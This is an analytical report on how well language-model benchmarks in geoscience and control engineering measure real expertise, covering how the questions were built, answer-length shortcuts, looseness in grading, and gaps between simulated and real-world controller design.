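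The retention rate alone is more useful than the headline score, which also rewards variety among a model's three responses. The score is r / [10(s̄ − 0.9)], where r is the retention rate and s̄ measures how similar the three responses are to their average, so it rises steeply as s̄ falls towards 0.9. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the comparison, had a retention rate of only 8% but finished fifth of eleven, ahead of GPT-4o and Grok-3, because its three poor answers differed from one another more than the other models' answers did.

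*MSEarth* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) started from 289,891 figures, such as satellite images and weather maps, extracted from 64,560 papers. GPT-4o expanded each figure's caption using the passages that discuss the figure, then wrote questions based on the figure and both captions. The people or models taking the test see only the figure and the original caption, so the answer can depend on reasoning that appears only in the body of the paper.

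Five models answered the questions under the same conditions as a test-taker, and most got about 70% right. The team discarded any question that all five got right. It then gave the models the difficult questions again with the expanded caption, and classed a question as needing specialist knowledge if more than 60% of the models now answered it correctly. The team gave the remaining questions to the three largest models, kept those that most of the three answered correctly, and labelled these questions hard.

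Annotators with master's degrees and a background in Earth sciences then checked a sample of 3,000 multiple-choice questions, and the team removed the 216 invalid ones. The annotators found 26% of the hard questions invalid (77 of 300), compared with 4% of the specialist ones. This supports the suspicion about EarthSE, since questions that models keep failing are much more likely than others to be invalid.

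The annotators could see the expanded caption and GPT-4o's reasoning. That let them check that an answer agreed with the paper, but it doesn't show that anyone could work the answer out from the figure. Three doctoral students in Earth sciences averaged 87% on 300 of the specialist questions, which is better evidence that people who know the field must be able to answer most of them. The best of three models scored 53% on the same 300. On the full multiple-choice set, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 68.8% overall, with 80.5% on questions about what the image shows and 65.1% on those that require scientific reasoning.

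An item that has to be answerable from one paper loses some context whichever model writes it. A paper reports what one group found with one set of data, but when GPT-4 removes the reference to the paper, the item presents the finding as a general fact. One fill-in-the-blank item in EarthSE asks about the winds that two versions of a climate model project during El Niño. The answer is "200 hpa, stronger", which gives an atmospheric pressure level and how the winds differ between the versions. A good climate scientist might guess the pressure level, but would probably have to read the paper to know which version projects stronger winds.

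Questions drawn from a single paper also leave out disagreement between papers. A researcher who answers from a later study that contradicts the source will lose the point, and no question can test the ability to judge which of two conflicting results to trust.

Questions can also contain errors. Another EarthSE sample asks about sapropel S1, a layer of dark, organic-rich sediment in the Mediterranean, and ties it to the "last interglacial", a warm period about 125,000 years ago. Geologists date S1 to roughly 10,000 to 6,000 years ago, so the question appears to confuse two layers. A model could still answer correctly without knowing any geology by choosing the longest option, which is over one and a half times as long as any other.

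### Textbook questions and their shortcuts

Ermilov (2026), in *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience*, measured this kind of shortcut directly. GPT-5.2 wrote the benchmark's 505 four-option questions, basing 262 on a petroleum geoscience textbook, 219 on a textbook about well logging (measuring rock properties down a borehole) and 24 on a Dutch university's open course material.

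A program converted the books to text and split them into chapters. GPT-5.2 then read each chapter, along with 475 lines of instructions, and wrote 5 to 12 questions. Ermilov told it to test concepts and not to copy sentences, partly because copyright protects an author's wording but not the ideas. GPT-5.2 also had to write a rationale for each question. This was a useful check because when it could not write a coherent rationale, the answer was often wrong or invented.

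Ermilov, a petrophysicist, did all the manual checking, closely comparing 2 to 5 questions per chapter with the source. Ermilov also rewrote 55 questions that referred to "the chapter" or "the text" and corrected the grammar of 12 more, then reviewed the whole set in batches, using language models to flag inconsistencies. This final audit found one problem, a question whose source used inconsistent units. No second expert has reviewed the set, although specialists can now take the test and report errors on a public website.

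The more serious problem was that a candidate could often find the right answer without understanding the question, by picking the longest option. The correct option was longer than all the others in over 55% of the questions, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Writers of exam questions often make this mistake, because a correct statement needs qualifications that a wrong one does not. GPT-5.2 was also given bad examples. The prompt told it to balance the lengths, but the longest option was correct in two of the three sample questions.

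Individual words also gave away answers. "Always" appeared 49 times, only in wrong options, and "may" appeared 13 times, only in correct ones. The table shows the results of Ermilov's repairs.

| Shortcut | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Correct option is the longest | Over 55% of questions | 43.2% of questions |
| Average length of correct and wrong options | 86.6 and 69.8 characters | 86.6 and 74.0 characters |
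| "Always" | 49 uses, all in wrong options | Replaced by synonyms |
| "Invariably", "necessarily", "inherently", "consistently" | – | 47 uses, all in wrong options |
| "May" | 13 uses, all in correct options | 13 uses in correct options, 13 in wrong ones |

Replacing "always" with "invariably" stops a program that searches for "always" from finding it, but a language model treats the two words as synonyms. Ermilov's use of "may" has a different drawback, because changing wrong options such as "has no effect" to "may have no effect" weakens the claim and makes it harder to call false.

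The remaining shortcuts can raise a weak model's score more than a strong one's. Ermilov argues that they should matter little for comparing models, because the same patterns apply to every question and so would help all models equally. But a model gains from them only on questions it can't already answer. As in the pump example, a model that knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + 0.25(1 − k). If it picks the longest option when unsure, and that option is right as often on these questions as on the others, it scores k + 0.432(1 − k). The shortcut therefore adds 0.182(1 − k) to the score, which is large when k is small and almost nothing when k is near 1.

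If a model that knows half the answers picked the longest option when unsure instead of guessing evenly, its score would rise from 62.5% to 71.6%. The score of a model that knows 90% would rise from 92.5% to 94.3%. The gap between them would shrink from 30 points to about 23, but their ranking would stay the same because both use the shortcut in the same way. The ranking can change if only one model uses it. A model that knows 60% of the answers and picks the longest option when unsure scores 77.3%, while a model that knows 66% and guesses evenly scores 74.5%.

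Ermilov also correctly points out that a candidate who always chose the longest option would be wrong more often than right, but that candidate's score should be compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

The published results do not show how much the models rely on option length. The models chose the longest option in 38% to 47% of questions, but a model that answered every question correctly would choose it in 43.2%. As Ermilov recognises, this makes it difficult to tell whether a model is exploiting length or knows the answer. A better test would compare each model's accuracy on questions where the longest option is correct with its accuracy on the others, adjusting for difficulty. Anyone could run this test, because Ermilov has released the results for every question.

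There is some indirect evidence that answer length affects scores. The longest option is correct in 55.6% of the questions labelled hard but only 40.5% of those labelled medium, and models at every level did worse on the medium questions than on the hard ones. Ermilov gives the weaker length clue as one possible reason, along with the larger number of calculations and comparisons in the medium questions. If the length clue is the reason, it has affected scores enough to reverse the order of two difficulty levels, and it would be risky to assume that it doesn't affect the order of models with similar scores.

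FormationEval was already close to saturation for leading models when it appeared in January 2026. Ermilov tested 72 models in December 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 504 of the 505 questions right (99.8%). Twenty models reached 95%. The benchmark still separates small models, which scored as low as 57.6%. Versions of GPT-5.2, the model that wrote the questions, scored 96.8% to 97.4%, so they missed 13 to 16 questions when they no longer had the chapter. Some of those questions may depend on the book's wording or have a debatable answer key.

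Some of the errors are real mistakes by the models. The hardest question is how segments of a sideways-moving fault must be offset for a basin to open between them, and 61 of the 72 models got it wrong. Most chose the opposite offset. The answer key agrees with standard structural geology, and the mistake could matter to someone interpreting a fault map. Ermilov says the total score is meant for comparing models and does not guarantee practical expertise.

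### Working data

Analysts studying a real flood or heat wave have to piece together the answer from reports, weather stations and satellites, which cover different areas and periods. Part of the work is deciding which records belong together. *EarthVerse* (Cui, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) is a benchmark built around this problem, with 405 tasks on 199 real disasters and extreme events.

Each event comes with a package of files, typically about 34. The question names the event and the decision to be made, but not the files to use, and an average task requires evidence from more than seven sources. A model can list, search and read files, inspect data, run Python code and submit an answer. In one task, on the 2021 heat wave in the Pacific Northwest, it has to tell an hourly temperature record from a coarser summary, find the right dates and compute heat and humidity over the same period.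 The arithmetic is simple, but a model that picks the wrong record will get the wrong result even if it calculates correctly.

Experts framed and verified the tasks with help from automated tools, and people checked every task before release. The team wrote a solution for each task and a program that recomputes the numerical answers from the files. Because another researcher can rerun the program, the answer key is better supported than one based on a model's reading of a single paper.

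Cui and colleagues also split the answers into 10,879 units, or about 27 per task. A unit might be a date range, a quantity or a physical mechanism. Among 25 systems, the highest average accuracy on these units was 84.65%, but none got at least 95% of a task's units right more than 34.81% of the time.

They interpret the gap as a sign that models can complete individual steps without keeping the whole chain of evidence consistent, but the numbers alone don't establish this. With 27 units, reaching 95% means making at most one mistake. If mistakes fell at random at a rate of about 15%, only around 7% of tasks would pass. The actual figure is several times higher, so the mistakes must be concentrated in some tasks, leaving others almost perfect. That may well be because one bad choice of source spoils many later answers, but some tasks could also simply be harder. The strict figure is still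 more informative for a user, since an analyst who has to find two or three errors in a report may need to check all of it.

EarthVerse's main score averages the correctness of the answer with a mark for the research behind it. A system can get full credit whether it starts from the reports or from the measurements. A full run of a frontier model takes about 17 rounds of interaction per task and costs more than $2,500, which will limit how many groups can repeat the results.

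*GeoR-Bench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, May 2026) has 440 geoscience tasks in which a model receives a satellite image, map or diagram and has to produce a changed version of it. The model may have to show how a river delta will grow, or locate an earthquake by drawing circles of the right radius around three seismic stations. Gemini 3 Flash compares the result with a target image and a marking guide for that type of task. To pass, an image must be scientifically correct, consistent with the original and of good visual quality.

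GPT-Image-2 did best, passing 42.7% of the tasks, and the best open model passed 10.3%. Most of the leading systems scored above 90 out of 100 for consistency, but their scores for scientific reasoning were lower and varied far more. FLUX.2 Pro produced the best-looking images but passed only 5.6% of the tasks, so a good-looking image of a delta is not evidence that a model can reason correctly about how sediment moves.

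The wording of the tasks also affected the results. Many prompts leave the science implicit. For example, a task may be to show a later stage of a delta, with no mention of new channels. When Zheng and colleagues rewrote a subset as explicit instructions, Nano Banana Pro rose from 35.0% to 46.3% and the best open model from 10.3% to 24.7%, while GPT-Image-2 gained less than three points. Explicit instructions remove some of the geoscience that the test is meant to measure, so lower scores on the original prompts are partly by design. But a model may also have known the process and failed to guess what output was expected.

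Small differences on this leaderboard mean little. Experts checked the automatic marking on only 48 samples, and the pass rates may be based on fewer tasks than they appear to be. Every published pass rate for landforms is a multiple of 2.5%, which suggests 40 tasks in that category, and the same arithmetic gives about 222 across all six categories. With so few tasks, GPT-Image-2's 3.5-point lead over the next system could easily be chance.

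Real events are also difficult to use as test questions. *TRACE* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested a seismology system on 104 workflow tasks and on the raw recordings of the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquakes in California. From the recordings, the system built a catalogue of 84,474 earthquakes and reached an explanation of the sequence that agrees with published studies. It was not given a target explanation, but those studies may have been in its language model's training data. *TRACE* also applied the system to a 2025–2026 sequence off Japan, which is too recent for the model to have learned much about. However, that sequence had no accepted explanation to mark the system's answer against.

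### What each source covers and omits

| Source | Examples | Who wrote the key | What it covers best | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exams | GeoBench | Exam setters | Knowledge expected of students at a known level | Questions with maps or diagrams, in this case, and most extended writing |
| Research papers | EarthSE, MSEarth | GPT-4 or GPT-4o, from one paper at a time | Specialised findings across many subfields | Conflicts between papers, and background that authors take for granted |
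| Textbooks | FormationEval | GPT-5.2, from one chapter at a time | Established concepts and methods | Messy data, and topics that the chosen books treat briefly |
| Working data | EarthVerse, GeoR-Bench | Experts and their programs, or a target image | Choosing and combining evidence, or predicting a visible change | Collecting the data, fieldwork, and events that nobody has yet explained |

The best scores range from 99.8% on FormationEval to 34.8% on EarthVerse's strict measure, but the benchmarks differ in more than their source. The teams tested different models at different times, and a four-option question is a much easier format than a report with 27 parts. EarthSE's two question sets come closest to isolating the effect of the source, but the harder papers may have led to more faulty questions as well as more demanding ones.

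The available material also affects how much each topic counts toward the score. FormationEval has 272 questions on petrophysics and 14 on production engineering, mainly because one of its two source books is about well logging. A company choosing a model to help with oil production would learn very little from the total score. It could look at the production questions separately, but there are only 14, so one answer changes the result by about seven percentage points.

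## Does solving control engineering problems show that a model can design a controller?

Most of the geoscience benchmarks compare an answer with a key. In control engineering, a benchmark can also test a model's answer by running it on a computer, because a controller is a formula or a short program. Researchers have tested language models on both textbook control problems and complete designs, which provides some evidence about whether success at one implies success at the other.

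A feedback controller measures a machine's behavior, compares it with a target, and adjusts an input to reduce the difference, called the error. A car's cruise control, for example, measures speed and adjusts the throttle. Engineers call the machine the plant. The designer chooses the rule that turns the error into an adjustment. The car is slow to regain its speed after a hill if the rule reacts too weakly, and its speed may swing above and below the target if the rule reacts too strongly. The designer's equations only approximate the plant, so the controller must also be robust, meaning it still works when the load is heavier or the motor weaker than the equations assume.

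### One problem with many right answers

Kevian, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Capabilities of Large Language Models in Control Engineering*, introduced ControlBench, a suite of undergraduate control problems. Their opening example is a cruise control for a car that obeys this equation:

2085 dv/dt + 23.2v = 40u + 108.4 − F

Here v is the speed in metres per second, u is the throttle setting and F is the pull of gravity on a slope. The controller must hold 29 m/s, recover from a change of slope in about ten seconds and avoid oscillation. It has the form u = 14.11 + Kp·e + Ki∫e dt, where e is the error, 29 − v. The Kp term responds to the present error, and the Ki term adds up past errors, so the throttle keeps changing until the error is gone. The designer must choose the gains Kp and Ki.

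Substituting the controller into the car's equation and differentiating gives a second-order equation for the error. Its characteristic equation is:

2085s² + (23.2 + 40Kp)s + 40Ki = 0

The roots of this equation, which engineers call poles, determine how an error changes over time. A pole at −0.5 produces a term that shrinks as exp(−0.5t), a pair of complex poles produces oscillation, and a pole with a positive real part makes the error grow.

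The designer can place the poles by matching the equation to the standard form s² + 2ζωs + ω² = 0. The natural frequency ω sets the speed of the response, and the damping ratio ζ sets how much it oscillates. With ζ = 1, the lowest damping ratio that avoids oscillation, the response settles to within 5% in about 4.75/ω seconds, so settling in ten seconds requires ω = 0.475. Matching the coefficients gives Ki = 2085 × 0.475² ÷ 40 = 11.76 and Kp = (2 × 0.475 × 2085 − 23.2) ÷ 40 = 48.94.

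Many other pairs of gains would work. A slightly higher natural frequency gives a faster recovery, and a damping ratio somewhat above 1 also prevents oscillation. A program that compared each answer with 48.94 and 11.76 would reject most good designs.

A design can also pass this calculation and still behave badly. When the driver changes the set speed, the car's response depends on a transfer function, the ratio (40Kp·s + 40Ki) / (2085s² + (23.2 + 40Kp)s + 40Ki). The numerator equals zero at s = −Ki/Kp, here about −0.24, and this value is called a zero of the transfer function. It reflects the error that the Ki term accumulates while the car speeds up, which the car can only reduce by exceeding the set speed for a while. With the reference gains, the overshoot is about 13% of the change in set speed, even though the poles alone suggest none.

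GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra described the design steps for this problem but gave no usable gains, and the experts marked both wrong. Claude 3 Opus chose target poles of −0.1 and −0.2 but calculated gains of 48.1 and 10.4, which put the poles at −0.33 and −0.60. Kevian and colleagues call this a minor calculation error in a correct line of reasoning. But the target poles would have left the car close to its lowest speed ten seconds after the start of a hill, so the error turned a design that was too slow into an acceptable one. A marker who tested only the final gains would probably pass this answer, and would have to follow the reasoning to find the two mistakes.

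The researchers then added a limit of 1% on overshoot. Opus did not account for the zero until they told it to consider zeros. It then proposed Kp = 200 and Ki = 5, which kept the overshoot below 1%. But these gains put one pole at about −0.025, so the car recovers lost speed slowly on a hill. On a 3° slope it would lose only about 0.13 m/s, but after ten seconds it would have regained only about 20% of that. The problem doesn't specify how much lost speed is tolerable, so it is unclear whether the design meets the ten-second requirement.

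### How the leader changed with the format

ControlBench has 147 problems from a textbook and from courses at the universities of Michigan and Illinois. In April 2024, a panel of control experts marked the answers of three models. ControlBench-C is a multiple-choice version of 100 of the problems, which people without a control background can mark.

| Model | ControlBench (%) | After self-check (%) | ControlBench-C (%) | After self-check (%) |
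|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 58.5 | 68.7 | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-4 | 45.6 | 47.6 | 64 | 78 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 34.0 | 38.8 | 56 | 75 |

The total score on the open problems was a poor measure of design ability even then. Only 24 of the problems come under "control system design". Opus solved 8 of them, GPT-4 7 and Gemini 6. The models did much better on background mathematics, where Opus solved 21 of 28.

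The self-check scores are also easy to misread. The researchers asked a model to check its work only when its first answer was wrong, so the score could rise but never fall. An engineer who doesn't know the answer would have to ask for a check every time, and the model might then replace some correct answers with wrong ones. In the multiple-choice version, a model could also infer from the request that its first choice was wrong. Guessing among the other three options would then fix a third of its errors on average. GPT-4 fixed 14 of 36, which is hardly better than that, while Opus fixed 24 of 41.

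Opus led GPT-4 by 13 percentage points on the open problems but trailed it by 5 on the multiple-choice ones. The 5-point gap is less than one standard error of the difference, so it could easily be due to chance. The 13-point lead is a little over two standard errors, so it is less likely to be luck. The scores are therefore better evidence that Opus lost its lead on the multiple-choice problems than that GPT-4 overtook it. Each score also comes from a single set of answers, and Kevian and colleagues warn that the models can answer the same question very differently on different attempts.

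The choice of problems may have contributed, because the multiple-choice version leaves out those that involve complicated reasoning or proofs, and Opus may have been strongest on those. But this can't be the whole explanation, because all seven problems on advanced topics appear in both versions. On these, Opus fell from six correct to three in the multiple-choice version, while GPT-4 rose from five to seven.

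The multiple-choice format probably mattered too. In one problem, the gain factor is 2, the pole lies at −2 and the zero at −1, and the model has to find how the output responds when the input jumps from 0 to 1. Opus incorrectly derived 2 − 2exp(−2t), but it picked the correct option, 1 + exp(−2t), in the multiple-choice version. Two quick checks are enough to find that option, since the pole at −2 rules out two others and the final value rules out another. Multiple-choice questions also require a definite answer, which may have helped GPT-4, since it had offered only an outline for the cruise control.

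The same format may have hurt Opus. It had solved many of the open problems step by step, but the multiple-choice instructions required the letter first and a short justification after it, which left no room to work out the answer beforehand. Nobody has separated these explanations, although a simple way would be to compare the models' open and multiple-choice results on the same 100 problems over several runs.

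### Marking a design by running it

*Toward Engineering AGI* presents EngDesign, a 2025 benchmark of 101 design tasks in nine fields, including control, robotics, structural design and analog circuits. The model fills in a form with its design, which may be a few parameters or a piece of code. Grading uses simulation, for example in MATLAB for a controller or a circuit simulator for an amplifier. Each design gets a score out of 100 and passes only if it meets every requirement. Every task has a reference design that passes, so the requirements are achievable.

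The best of twelve models, OpenAI's o3, passed 34.4% of the time. Its average score was 49 out of 100, which means many of its failed designs met some of the requirements. On the 18 control tasks, it passed 35.2% of the time. No model passed any of the analog circuit tasks, even after ten rounds of feedback, but there are only five of these tasks, and some models earned partial scores of about 30.

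More than 40 contributors, mainly graduate students and researchers, proposed 186 tasks, and reviewers accepted 101. The paper acknowledges that the mix of tasks reflects the contributors' expertise. Control and signal processing have 18 tasks each, mechanical systems has seven, and chemical engineering has none. This mix can affect the ranking. If each of the nine fields counted equally, o3 would average 31.1% and fall behind two other OpenAI configurations, o3-high at 32.5% and o4-mini-high at 32.2%. These differences are small, but o3's lead in the original ranking is also small.

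Engineers rarely get a design right at the first attempt, so the team also let four models revise their work on 71 of the tasks. After each attempt, the model received its score and the simulation log. By the tenth round, o3 passed almost 60%. However, the same program produced both the feedback and the final pass-or-fail result, so a model could adjust its design to that simulation without making it work more generally.

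The harness can matter more than the choice of model. *AI Control Scientist* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using a language model to design controllers, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the default model. The table shows pass rates on 50 stable second-order systems and 50 higher-order, more complex ones.

| Method | Second-order stable (%) | Higher-order (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, one attempt | 0 | 8 |
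| Model with feedback | 4 | 20 |
| Model with worked examples and feedback | 64 | 40 |
| ControlAgent, an earlier agent system | 98 | 54 |
| AI Control Scientist | 98 | 74 |
| PIDtune, a conventional tuning tool | 82 | 50 |

In AI Control Scientist, the language model chooses the controller's structure and the search range, and a numerical optimiser finds the gains. The 98% is therefore a result for the whole system. The first row, where the conventional tool does far better, is more relevant to a firm planning to use the model by itself.

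Newer agents still fail many tasks in engineering software. The benchmark *SimuVerity* (October 2026) tests whether agents can build models in Simulink, a program for simulating systems as block diagrams. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with an overall score of 42.9, and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7. Across six agent systems, 69% of attempts produced a model that ran, but only 48% met the basic conditions for a qualified engineering design. Robustness and recovery from disturbances were among the weakest areas.

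On *EngiWorld* (September 2026), a benchmark of tasks in professional engineering software, Claude Opus 5 scored 44.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.6. They were nearly level on tasks done through typed commands, at 48.6 and 47.9. Opus 5's lead came from tasks done through a graphical interface, where it scored 40.5 and Sol scored 28.6. The overall gap is therefore weak evidence that Opus 5 is better at engineering.

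### Six newer models and a loose pass mark

In *Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design* (August 2026), Zhou, Xie and colleagues, a different team from the one behind EngiBench, tested six more recent models. Their suite, CoDyControlBench, has 132 simulated systems, such as masses joined by springs and dampers, each with one to six independent motions to control. Some are nonlinear, and some change over time.

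For each system, the model designs two kinds of controller. A PID controller is like the cruise control above with an extra term for how fast the error is changing. A sliding-mode controller drives the system towards a chosen relation between the error and its rate of change and holds it there. The model receives the system's equations and a code template. It has three attempts, with feedback after each, and the best successful one counts.

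| Model | All designs (%) | PID (%) | Sliding mode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.4 | 86.1 | 94.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.3 | 75.0 | 89.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.0 | 40.2 | 75.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.1 | 47.2 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 50.0 | 34.6 | 65.4 |

These pass rates are much higher than EngDesign's, partly because the requirements are looser. Each motion must reach a target value of 5 and stay within 2% of it for the last second of a five-second simulation, but it may overshoot by up to 100%. A robot joint could swing to almost twice the intended position and still pass, which would be unacceptable on most machines. Zhou and colleagues say their criteria check feasibility, not safety.

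The simulations also leave out measurement noise, outside disturbances and actuator limits, which are common reasons to keep gains low. On the systems with four or more motions, GPT-5.5's median Kp was 78 and Qwen's was 8. Qwen's controllers almost never became unstable, but 68% ended outside the permitted band. GPT-5.5 did take the precaution of capping the controller's output in 98% of designs, but the benchmark can't show how either model's approach would perform with a noisy sensor.

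The most surprising result here is the gap of 37 percentage points between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were nearly level on *SimuVerity*. The two benchmarks use different tasks and different harnesses, so it is hard to know which explains the different results. A reader who saw only one of the benchmarks could get the wrong idea of how the two models compare at engineering design in general.

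### ControlHarbor: designs that face unseen conditions

*ControlHarbor* (Wei, Ali and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark with stricter conditions. It has 44 tasks on 13 simulated plants, from a pendulum to a line of 20 vehicles and a walking humanoid. An agent gets one hour at a computer terminal, without network access, to write a single Python file that turns measurements into actions. The rules exclude neural networks and gradient-based learning, so that an engineer can read the finished controller.

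Each simulated run has a seed, a number that fixes the starting state and the random noise. The agent can try its controller on five seeds. A separate program then grades the controller on seeds the agent has never seen (40 in the walking and hopping tasks).

The task is to find a controller π that satisfies up to three conditions:

- Pr[ξ ⊨ φₖ] ≥ 1 − ε for every plant model θ in Θ
- J(π) ≥ ρ·J(π_RL)
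- C(π) = 1

In the first condition, ξ is the path that the plant follows in a run, and φₖ is a requirement such as "walk at least 8 metres without falling". The probability is over seeds, and ε is 0.1, so the controller must succeed at least 90% of the time. It must do so for every version of the plant in the set Θ, not just on average. Θ may include a version with weaker motors or less friction.

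The second condition, which applies only to some tasks, compares the design's expected return, J, with that of a controller trained by reinforcement learning, π_RL. The return is the total reward the simulator gives during a run. In reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error over many simulated steps. With ρ = 0.9, the design must reach 90% of the learned controller's return. Some tasks also include an additional test, C.

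The number of seeds matters because a poor controller can succeed on a few by chance. If a controller fails with probability p, it succeeds in all n independent runs with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ and solving for p gives the Clopper–Pearson upper bound for a perfect record, 1 − δ^(1/n). At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the failure probability is at most 0.072 after 40 successes in 40 runs. After five successes in five runs, the bound is only 0.45, so the controller could still plausibly fail almost half the time.

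However, the lower figure applies only if no trial fails. The grader accepts 36 successes out of 40, and with four failures the same method gives an upper bound of about 21% on the failure rate. A controller that passes may therefore fail more often than the 10% that the formal condition allows.

Grading on unseen seeds made a large difference. Wei and colleagues ran 330 sessions with three models from Anthropic, and 115 did not pass. In 42 of those, the agent's last test on the five visible seeds had met the 90% mark. A benchmark that graded on the visible seeds would have accepted many of the designs from those 42 sessions.

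The overall pass rate of 65% combines very different tasks. Agents passed 92 of 199 sessions on the three plants with legs (a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a humanoid). They passed 123 of 131 on the other ten plants, nearly always with a textbook method. The mix also distorts the comparison between models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted only the plants with legs and passed 34% of its sessions, while Claude Opus 5.5 passed 77% overall and 58% on the plants with legs.

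### Matching reinforcement learning, and staying upright

The parity tasks require a legged robot to cover a set distance and reach 90% of the learned controller's return. Each model had three sessions per task, nine in all.

| Plant | Distance (m) | Learned controller's return | Return required | Sessions passed | Best return from a passing design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 18 | 3,532 | 3,179 | 1 of 9 | 3,450 |
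| Walker | 20 | 4,701 | 4,231 | 3 of 9 | 5,265 |
| Humanoid | 15 | 5,579 | 5,020 | 3 of 9 | 6,315 |

A coding agent can write a readable program that performs about as well as a trained neural network, but usually not within an hour. The comparison also depends on how good the learned controllers are. Each comes from a single training run, and the one for the humanoid never covers the 15 metres required of the agents' designs.

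The team re-ran the successful designs with a heavier torso, less friction, weaker motors, stronger gravity and, for the humanoid, a push. Most failed under several of these changes. All three humanoid designs fell on every run when the motors were 20% weaker, and the best hopper design fell under every change.

The results were better when the task required robustness from the start. At a modest pace, agents produced designs that withstood four such changes in six of nine hopper sessions, all nine walker sessions and six of nine humanoid sessions. The next table compares the humanoid designs with learned controllers. The last column covers two controllers, both trained on randomly varied physics and pushes. The one in the bottom three rows was also trained with noise and delay.

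| Humanoid task | Agent sessions passed | Ordinary learned controller | Learned controller with varied training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk 3 m under four physical changes | 6 of 9 | Fails | Passes |
| Walk 8 m with a return of 5,020, under five changes | 2 of 9 | Passes | Fails |
| Walk 3 m under physical changes, noise and delay | 3 of 9 | Fails | Narrowly fails |
| Walk 3 m under 100-newton pushes | 0 of 9 | Fails | Passes |
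| All of these disturbances together | 0 of 9 | Fails | Narrowly fails |

Wei and colleagues emphasise the second row, where two agent designs succeeded and varied training did not. But they chose the changes in that task from ones the ordinary learned controller could already handle, so that controller was bound to pass. The row shows that an agent can combine speed with robustness, but not that agents do this better than reinforcement learning in general.

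It is debatable how much the fragile designs should count against the models. The agents had an hour, and the parity tasks gave no credit for designs that still worked with a weak motor, so it made sense to spend the time on speed. But a competent engineer knows that motors wear and loads vary, and would normally allow for this without being told. If real specifications don't mention wear and varying loads, the parity designs may be a better guide than the robust ones to what a client would get.

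Some of the failures may reflect the time limit. Two tasks required a humanoid to walk 8 metres and 15 metres. Agents that started from an empty controller passed the 8-metre task in 4 of 9 sessions and the 15-metre task in 2 of 10. When they started from a controller that already passed an easier task, they passed in 7 of 8 sessions and 7 of 9. Engineers often adapt an existing design, so starting from a working controller may be closer to ordinary work.

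None of these studies gave the same models both textbook problems and design tasks, which would be the most direct way to find out whether one score predicts the other. ControlHarbor's evidence is indirect. Its agents clearly knew the standard methods, and even on the legged plants they used established designs from the robotics literature. Sessions differed in whether the agents could make a known method work on a difficult plant within the hour.

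### What a simulation leaves out

A simulation tests a finite number of cases. For some controllers, an engineer can prove that the system is stable for every starting state in some region, or that it can never enter a dangerous state. No ControlHarbor task requires such a proof. For the line of vehicles, the grader varies the lead vehicle's speed at a range of frequencies and checks that the disturbance doesn't grow towards the back. This could miss a problem at a frequency it doesn't test. The textbook methods for the simpler plants come with proofs, but these apply to idealised equations.

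ControlHarbor also doesn't test controllers on hardware. *Revisiting the "Push-T" Robot Manipulation Task with Agentic Robotics* (2026) warns that a coding agent tends to treat the simulator as a complete description of the task. The agent may then rely on the way the simulator calculates contact between objects, or on exact measurements that a real robot doesn't have. A real machine also has delays, sensors that drift out of calibration, and parts that bend. ControlHarbor simulates some noise, delay and changes in friction, but only in forms that its designers anticipated.

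There is little evidence from hardware that models can design controllers. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model on GPT-5.5's worked examples and used it to tune a controller for a one-joint arm with an artificial muscle. The arm reached the target angle in all three trials, but in only one of three when the small model was trained without the reasoning. They did not try any of the six large models on the arm.

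Coding agents have achieved more on real robots in other kinds of work. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes ENPIRE, a system in which agents repeatedly reset a scene, run a robot, check the result and refine the robot's control policy. The policies reached a 99% success rate on dexterous tasks such as organising a box of pins. But success on a real robot doesn't always show that an agent can design a controller. Wei and colleagues point out that in some robot experiments the platform already supplies the low-level feedback, which ControlHarbor's agents have to write themselves.

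## Can a benchmark test work with engineering documents and drawings?

A controller or a bracket that works in simulation can still break a rule. Before a design is built, an engineer usually has to check it against a requirements document that may run to hundreds of pages. The engineer must find the relevant rule, identify the part it governs in the drawing, and decide whether that part complies. A model can fail at any of these steps, so a wrong verdict alone doesn't show which ability the model lacks.

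### The rulebook of a student racing car

*DesignQA* (Doris, Grandi and colleagues, 2024) covers all three steps with 1,451 questions (later papers sometimes count 1,449). The questions are about the 140-page rulebook of Formula SAE, the student racing competition, and a car that an MIT team designed to those rules. Models have to produce a design in EngDesign, discussed above, but in DesignQA they only answer questions about a finished one.

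The questions fall into three segments, each with two subsets. In rule extraction, the model quotes a rule when given its number, or lists every rule that concerns a term such as "suspension". In rule comprehension, it names a part highlighted in pink in six views of the car, or decides whether a named part is visible in a close-up. In rule compliance, it judges whether the car obeys a given rule, using either a dimensioned drawing or performance data such as a stress simulation, and explains its answer.

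The table gives results for GPT-4o, the best of the five models the team tested in 2024. In one set-up, it received the whole rulebook, about 70,000 tokens, with every question. In the other, a search program supplied only the 12 to 15 passages that seemed most relevant, at less than a tenth of the cost. All scores run from 0 to 1.

| Subset | Items | Metric | Random baseline | Whole rulebook | Retrieved passages |
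|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (quote a rule) | 1,192 | Word F1 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Compilation (list the rules on a topic) | 30 | Rule F1 | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Definition (name the part) | 31 | Character F1 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Presence (is the part visible?) | 62 | Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Dimension (does the drawing comply?) | 120 | Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Functional performance (do the data comply?) | 16 | Accuracy | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.75 |

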